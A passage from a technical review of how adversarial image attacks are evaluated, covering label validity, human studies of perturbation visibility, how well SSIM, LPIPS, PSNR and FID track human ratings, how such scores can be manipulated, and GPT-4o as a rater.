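A quality threshold can't reliably separate attacked images that still match their labels from those that don't, because a small change can replace the labelled object. Suppose a bird covers 5% of a photograph and an attacker replaces it with a pineapple. If SSIM is 0.2 in that area and 1 everywhere else, the average is 0.96. Faint static over the whole photograph might lower SSIM to 0.85 but leave the bird easy to recognise. A minimum SSIM of 0.90 would accept the pineapple image and reject the one with static, even though only the second still shows a bird. LPIPS also averages over the image, so an LPIPS threshold can fail in the same way.

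Tramèr and colleagues prove a more general result. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. Anyone with such a distance could build a perfect classifier:

1. Choose one labelled example of each class.
2. Measure the distance from a new image to each example.
3. Give the new image the label of the closest example.

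Constructing an aligned distance is therefore at least as hard as solving the classification problem. If SSIM or LPIPS were aligned, we could use it in place of the classifier under test.

With a very strict threshold, almost every image that passes may still match its label on a particular dataset, but the threshold will also reject harmless changes such as a one-pixel shift. Researchers would still need people to confirm that the threshold works for their images and attack.

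Checking a random sample is often enough to correct a success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds on 600 of 1,000 correctly classified images, and people check a random 200 of those successes and find that 20 no longer match their labels. About 10% of the successes are invalid, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, so the attack produced about 540 valid errors. The failures need a check too, because the model is also wrong when it keeps the original label for an image that no longer matches it.

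### Does the change have to be invisible?

Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real system that attackers could defeat only with undetectable changes. Many papers use the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash, but they point out that the attacker could more easily cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. Spammers build their images from scratch, so there is no original to compare them with. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. A less noticeable change may help an attacker, for instance by delaying detection, but is often unnecessary.

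Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defence against small-norm changes may offer little protection against visible ones. The MNIST model from Mądry and colleagues was the strongest known defence against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Altering only the background of each digit left the digit readable but reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random position and angle also caused errors, and finding one typically took only six queries.

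The main reply is that researchers never meant small norms to describe real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended them as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Evaluation is easy if no change within the budget can alter the true label, because researchers can then test a model on many new images without asking anyone to label them. Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the critique, adds in a note that work on small changes can be useful basic research if it shows how neural networks succeed or fail.

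Gilmer and colleagues respond that the best defences are mostly optimised for the chosen norm and don't seem to protect against other attacks. The invalid CIFAR-10 images are a further problem, because the toy problem is easy to evaluate only while the labels stay correct. Small budgets are still useful for comparing defences under fixed rules, but researchers can no longer assume the labels are correct when they test the strongest models.

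Whether an attack needs valid labels, an invisible change or neither depends on the claim:

| Claim | Must people still give the original label? | Must the change be invisible? |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier made a mistake on an altered photograph | Yes | No |
| People withstand the attack better than the classifier | Yes | No |
| A pirated film gets past a copyright filter | Yes, the film must be recognisable | No |
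| Nobody can tell the altered photograph from the original | Yes, this follows from the claim | Yes |
| No change of up to 8/255 can alter the classifier's answer | No | No |
| A thief can unlock a stolen phone with some image | No | No |

A claim that the classifier's answer never changes within 8/255 is only about the classifier's output. That answer can be correct throughout the range only if the true label also stays the same.

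## Do the quality scores agree with what people see?

Quality scores match human judgement fairly well when attacks add different amounts of noise to a photograph. They can be badly wrong when attacks recolour or regenerate the picture, and an attacker can also manipulate a score directly.

### Do people notice norm-bounded changes?

People notice many of the changes that the usual ℓ∞ budgets allow. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, surveyed 330 people online. Each person judged ten photographs of birds, each in a clean version and four versions attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest changes. At 4/255, RobustBench's budget for ImageNet, they recognised most of the attacked pictures as perturbed, and at 8/255 they recognised more than 80%.

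The survey made detection easier than it would normally be. Participants first saw examples of clean and perturbed pictures, so they knew what to look for. They also saw each photograph five times and could compare the versions from memory.

Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, tested perturbations that protect photographs of faces from image generators trained to imitate a particular person. At each budget, 26 volunteers looked at 30 pairs of photographs, a protected one beside its original, and said which was perturbed or that both were the same. They were right 35.0% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

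Xu and colleagues treat 35% as chance, because someone choosing at random among three answers would be right a third of the time. But the two photographs always differed, so a volunteer who saw no difference and answered "the same" was always wrong. People could score 35% if they saw no difference, answered "the same" for 30% of the pairs and guessed between the photographs for the other 70%. They could also score 35% if they spotted the perturbed photograph in 35% of the pairs and answered "the same" for the rest. How often people wrongly picked the clean photograph would show which explanation is closer.

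How visible a perturbation is depends on its pattern as well as its size. In the experiment from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* described in the first section, ten people picked the 20 most altered-looking images out of 40, all attacked at ε = 16. The table compares their choices with the average size of each attack's changes in the paper's main experiment. The PSNR values are approximations calculated from the paper's reported ℓ2 sizes.

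| Attack | Average change per pixel value | PSNR | Share of images picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 15.0 steps | 24.4 dB | 54% |
| AnyAttack | 13.8 steps | 24.9 dB | 84% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 9.7 steps | 27.1 dB | 32% |
| M-Attack | 7.7 steps | 28.9 dB | 30% |

PSNR correctly separates the two more visible attacks from the two less visible ones, but it is a poor guide within each pair. Although SSA-CWA changed pixel values slightly more than AnyAttack, people picked its images much less often. M-Attack's PSNR is nearly 2 dB higher than M-Attack-V2's, but people could hardly tell the two apart.

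### Detection rates and false alarms

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean images that people call perturbed. Four out of five images in the bird survey were perturbed, so someone who answered "perturbed" every time would have detected every attack and been right 80% of the time. Redgrave and Czajka also plot how often people called the clean images perturbed, which gives a baseline for the detection rates.

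In a second experiment in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, participants labelled 50 images, 25 clean and 25 attacked with M-Attack-V2. At ε = 16, they detected 42% of the attacked images and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean ones. At ε = 8, they detected 27.4% and raised false alarms on 6.9%.

A simple model can correct for the false alarms. Suppose people really see the change in a share s of the attacked images, and call the others altered as often as they do clean images. Then:

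detection rate = s + (1 − s) × false-alarm rate

This gives s = 41% at ε = 16 and 22% at ε = 8. Some of the detections at ε = 8 were probably guesses, so the budget made more difference than the raw detection rates suggest.

The three studies give very different answers at the same budget:

| Study | Pictures | Task | Result at 8/255 | Result at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Birds | Judge each picture, with five versions of each in the set | Over 80% detected | Not tested |
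| Xu and colleagues | Faces | Find the perturbed picture in a pair | 60.8% correct | 88.3% correct |
| *Pushing the Frontier* | Mixed photographs | Judge each picture, half of them clean | 27.4% detected | 42% detected |

The percentages are not comparable because guessing produces a different score in each task and the studies used different attacks and pictures. People in the face study saw the original alongside, which should make detection easier, yet they did worse than people in the bird survey. Something else, such as the practice examples or the type of perturbation, must have outweighed that advantage.

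These results don't support a general claim that a given ε is imperceptible. The panel of election experts described in the first section accepted 16/255 as imperceptible for their material. At that budget, people found the perturbed face in 88.3% of pairs and detected 42% of attacked photographs without seeing the originals.

### Scores for norm-bounded attacks

Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, compared automated scores with human ratings on 10,586 pairs of clean and attacked photographs. They used twelve attacks on the classifier Inception-v3, most of them at several strengths, and kept only the images that fooled it. Sixty people took part, and 15 of them rated each pair as follows:

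1. Look at the two pictures side by side for five seconds.
2. If a difference is visible, rate how annoying it is. Ratings range from 0, for a very annoying change, to just under 80, for one that is visible but not annoying.
3. If no difference is visible, look at a map of the changes, amplified between 5 and 20 times. A change that shows up at 5 times gets 80, and one that stays invisible even at 20 times gets 100.

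The third step separates very faint perturbations from one another, but its ratings apply to the amplified map. In the photographs themselves, that person could not see any change rated 80 or above.

The table shows how closely several scores' rankings of the pictures match people's rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
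|---|---|
| ℓ∞ norm | 0.657 |
| SSIM | 0.827 |
| ℓ2 norm | 0.885 |
| PSNR | 0.885 |
| AHIQ, a neural-network score, with its original training | 0.457 |
| AHIQ, retrained on these ratings | 0.972 |
| A2SM, the researchers' own score | 0.978 |

PSNR and the ℓ2 norm have the same rank correlation because PSNR is calculated from the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm does worse, partly because it is the same whether an attack changes one pixel or all of them by a given amount.

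PSNR's high correlation partly reflects the wide range of attack strengths in the collection. The fast gradient sign method, for example, appears at budgets from about 1/255 to 20/255. Nearly any score that worsens as the changes grow will match people's ratings when the images differ this much. Comparing attacks that make changes of similar size is harder. In one example from Liu and colleagues, an attack that covered a photograph in static had a PSNR of 28.35 dB and a human rating of 33 out of 100. Another attack, which slightly warped the same photograph, had a lower PSNR of 27.36 dB but a much better rating of 58.

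AHIQ's performance depended heavily on its training data. Its developers had trained it on other kinds of distortion, and on adversarial images it did far worse than PSNR. After retraining, it easily beat PSNR. However, Liu and colleagues split their data by photograph, so the same twelve attacks appear in both the training and test sets, and the high correlations don't show that AHIQ or A2SM would work on a new kind of attack. When the researchers trained A2SM only on ordinary distortions such as blur and compression, its rank correlation on the attacked images was 0.875, slightly below PSNR's.

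PSNR also did poorly when Liu and colleagues tested the scores on PIPAL, a dataset that includes pictures restored by image-processing software. Its rank correlation was 0.255, compared with 0.843 for LPIPS. Restoration software can invent plausible detail that differs from the original pixel by pixel. Attacks based on image generators do this too, so PSNR's good results on static may not carry over to them.

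### Unrestricted attacks: no pass in SCOOTER

Unrestricted attacks have no norm limit, so claims that they are imperceptible depend entirely on how the pictures look. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested six of them on people. Three change colours:

- SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the picture.
- cAdv recolours regions with a network designed to colour photographs.
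- NCF (Natural Color Fool) gives each part of the scene colours drawn from real photographs.

The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models. The researchers ran all six on 2,966 ImageNet photographs against an adversarially trained classifier.

The study kept ratings from 346 people who passed checks for colour vision, understanding of the task and attention. Each person rated 50 clean photographs and 50 images from one attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They saw one picture at a time, without its original. The ratings therefore measure whether an attacked image looks suspicious on its own, which is an easier test for an attack to pass than a side-by-side comparison.

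Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether attacked images look as real as clean ones. An ordinary significance test can't show that they do, because a small study may fail to detect a difference. The equivalence test starts by assuming that the average ratings of clean and attacked images differ by more than a chosen margin, and an attack passes only if the data rule that out. They set the margin at 0.2 points, based on how much the average rating of clean photographs varied across simulated groups of participants.

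| Attack | ASR | Average rating, attacked | Average rating, clean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

No attack passed, and even the smallest gap was more than five times the margin. The researchers then tested a seventh attack, a variant of the one that won the 2021 ImageNet contest, with another 50 people. It also failed, with a gap of 1.01, and it fooled the classifier on only 108 of the 2,966 photographs.

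The gap between the ratings of clean and attacked images is a better measure than the attacked ratings alone, because people who saw images from AdvPP or ACA also became less sure about the clean photographs, much as false alarms rise when a perturbation is hard to see. They also took longer, about 23 minutes on average compared with 18 or 19 in the other experiments. SemAdv looks slightly more convincing than ACA on the attacked ratings alone, but ACA has the smaller gap.

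The study was a stricter test of the attacks than everyday viewing, for two reasons. Participants knew that some pictures were modified and had seen examples, whereas someone scrolling past a photograph might notice nothing. The attacks also had to fool a robust classifier, which probably forced them to make larger changes. Fazlija and colleagues note that the colour changes are less pronounced in the sample images from the original NCF and cAdv papers. Weaker target models or a flattering choice of samples could explain the difference.

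Fazlija and colleagues' table suggests a trade-off between an attack's success rate and its imperceptibility, although they conclude that the two do not correlate. NCF has the highest success rate and the largest gap, AdvPP has the lowest success rate and the smallest gap, and the rank correlation between success rate and gap across all six attacks is 0.71. Six attacks are too few to establish the relationship, but the results fit the usual pattern in which more successful attacks do more visible damage.

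### The attack that people rated worst

The automated measures gave almost the opposite ranking. Fazlija and colleagues computed a Fréchet distance between the attacked and clean images using FID's formula, but the result is not FID itself because the features came from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, instead of Inception-v3. They also combined eight automated measures into an overall score. On each measure, the best of the six attacks received five points and the worst received none. The number of successful images below is calculated from each attack's ASR.

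| Attack | Human rating gap | Successful images | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance | Overall points (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | about 240 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 17 |
| ACA | 1.87 | about 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | 11 |
| SemAdv | 1.98 | about 420 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 21 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | about 1,340 | 696 | 0.408 | 21 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | about 910 | 548 | 0.074 | 19 |
| NCF | 2.72 | about 2,730 | 147 | 0.067 | 31 |

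Fréchet distance ranks the attacks in nearly the opposite order to people, with a rank correlation of −0.94 between the distance and the human gap. NCF has the best Fréchet distance and by far the most points, but people found it the least convincing attack. They found AdvPP the most convincing, though it has the worst distance.

Sample size may explain much of this reversal. The measures used all the successful images, so NCF had about eleven times as many as AdvPP. A Fréchet distance from a few hundred images is inflated, as the section on FID explained, and a few hundred photographs may also cover a different mix of subjects from the full set. Apart from cAdv, the distances rise steadily as the number of images falls. NCF's low Fréchet distance may therefore be partly due to its high success rate.

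The kernel distance supports this explanation. It also compares sets of DINOv2 features, but its usual estimator does not have the same bias in small samples. AdvPP moves from last place to second under this measure, and NCF falls from first to third. The rank correlation with the human gap rises from −0.94 to 0.2, which is still poor. Researchers could test the explanation directly by recomputing the Fréchet distance with 240 images from every attack, ideally of the same photographs.

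The study also tested 15 paired measures, including SSIM, LPIPS and PSNR, which compare each attacked image with its original. For each attack separately, the researchers checked whether images with better scores also looked more real to people. The best measure for SemAdv was TOPIQ, a neural-network score, with a rank correlation of 0.459. For each of the other five attacks, the best measure's correlation was between 0.097 and 0.267. SSIM was the worst on SemAdv, at 0.071, possibly because it largely ignores colour.

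These correlations are much lower than the 0.885 for PSNR in the study by Liu and colleagues, for several reasons:

- The raters did different tasks. Liu's participants saw each attacked image beside its original, as a paired measure does. SCOOTER's participants judged whether a single picture looked real. An attack can change the colour of a car completely and still leave a natural photograph, so the two judgments can disagree even when both are accurate.
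- Liu's collection mixed weak and strong perturbations from twelve attacks. SCOOTER's correlations compare images from one attack at one setting, which differ less in visible damage.
- Some of SCOOTER's ratings are noisy. Each NCF image received fewer than two ratings on average, which lowers any possible correlation. But each AdvPP image received about ten, and the best correlation there was still only 0.097.

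### Manipulating a score

LPIPS and FID rely on neural networks, so attackers can manipulate them with the same methods they use on classifiers. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) shows that such attacks can make FID misleadingly good or misleadingly bad.

To make good pictures score badly, they ran 100 steps of PGD on each photograph to move its Inception features as far as possible from their original values. On ImageNet, changes of at most 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 2.5 steps of 1/255, raised FID from 0 to 7,929. Half that budget raised it to 3,013. The attacked photographs look the same as the originals. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 0.01 raised the FID of real photographs to 473, compared with 36.9 for the image generator in the earlier section.

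To make bad pictures score well, Alfarra and colleagues adjusted random noise for each real photograph in the set until the noise's features resembled the photograph's. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 1.05 against ImageNet and 9.94 against CIFAR-10.

An attack on Inception-v3 can also unintentionally distort FID, because FID uses features from the same network. An attack on VGG can distort VGG-based LPIPS for the same reason.

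Attackers can also manipulate LPIPS. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), Ghildyal and Liu found that every similarity score they tested, including LPIPS, was vulnerable to perturbations too faint for people to notice. They took an original image and two distorted copies, noted which copy each score rated as closer to the original, and perturbed that copy until the score favored the other one.

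Even a score trained on human ratings of adversarial images can be raised while the image looks almost the same. Liu and colleagues took images they had already attacked and added a second perturbation of at most 0.005, designed to raise the rating predicted by one such score, A2SM. The predictions rose by an average of 0.09 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the strength of the first attack. An increase of 0.20 is enough to move an image from "annoying" to "slightly annoying". Liu and colleagues therefore recommend A2SM only for judging finished images, not for guiding an attack.

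### Attacks that optimise a score

An attack that minimises LPIPS needs a separate check of image quality, even if nobody intends to cheat. The attack searches for images that fool the classifier and have a low LPIPS. This favours images whose damage LPIPS underestimates as well as images that look good.

Suppose an attack finds 1,000 successful images that all look equally damaged to people. Their LPIPS scores average 0.10, with a random error of 0.02 (standard deviation). If the attack keeps the image with the lowest score, that score will typically be about 0.035. The attack appears to have cut the damage by almost two thirds, but the image looks no better than the other 999. Gradient-based attacks can exploit such errors much more effectively because they can search for them directly.

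The same applies to attacks that optimise SSIM, such as DASH and PDR. In the earlier comparison, PDR's lead over one ordinary attack nearly vanished at equal LPIPS. A second score is a more useful check if it works differently from the first. LPIPS with a VGG backbone is a weak check on an attack that minimised LPIPS with AlexNet, because attacks often transfer between networks. PSNR is harder to exploit in this way, since an attack can improve it only by making its changes smaller overall. But PSNR is a poor measure of how visible those changes are, so people need to do the final check.

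Robust versions of the scores are harder to manipulate because an attacker has to change the picture more to shift the score. R-LPIPS, introduced by Ghazanfari and colleagues in 2023, computes LPIPS with adversarially trained features. R-FID, from Alfarra and colleagues, replaces Inception with an adversarially trained version. They found that R-FID resisted pixel perturbations better than FID and also better distinguished generated images from real ones.

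Scores from these robust versions can't be compared with ordinary LPIPS or FID scores because they use different features. Robust classifiers still fail under larger or different attacks, and there is no reason to expect robust scores to avoid this. A network trained to ignore faint static might also miss static that people can see, so robust scores need to be checked against human ratings. An attack that minimises R-LPIPS needs a separate measure of image quality, as does one that minimises LPIPS.

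### Why researchers still use the scores

Automated scores are cheaper and easier to reproduce than human ratings. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a SCOOTER study of one attack costs about £215, and researchers would need a new study for each setting they wanted to compare. SSIM or LPIPS can score thousands of images at dozens of settings for almost nothing. Anyone with the same files and software can check those scores, while a new group of people on different screens may give different ratings.

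The scores are most dependable for comparing budgets within one attack, because the type of perturbation stays roughly the same while its strength changes. People's judgements and the scores then tend to change together. In the face study, correct answers rose from 35.0% to 88.3% as the budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255, a range over which the lowest possible PSNR falls by 12 dB. Researchers can reasonably rely on a paired score to tell whether doubling ε makes an attack more visible, but not whether recolouring a picture is less visible than adding static to it.

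A language model that accepts images may be a compromise. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, nearly the same instructions as their participants, and each image cost less than a fifth of a cent to rate. The model's average ratings ranked the six attacks much closer to the human order than the Fréchet distance did, with a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human gap. It correctly gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the clean photographs and negative ratings to 94.7% of the NCF images.

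But GPT-4o rated only 29.5% of the AdvPP images negatively. Its average rating for them was 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people's average was −0.52. GPT-4o was least reliable on the most convincing attack, where accurate ratings matter most. Attackers can also target such models directly, as the earlier experiments on commercial captioning models showed. Researchers can use a model's ratings to help decide which attacks are worth a human study, and a clear failure may make the study unnecessary, but people still need to confirm a pass.
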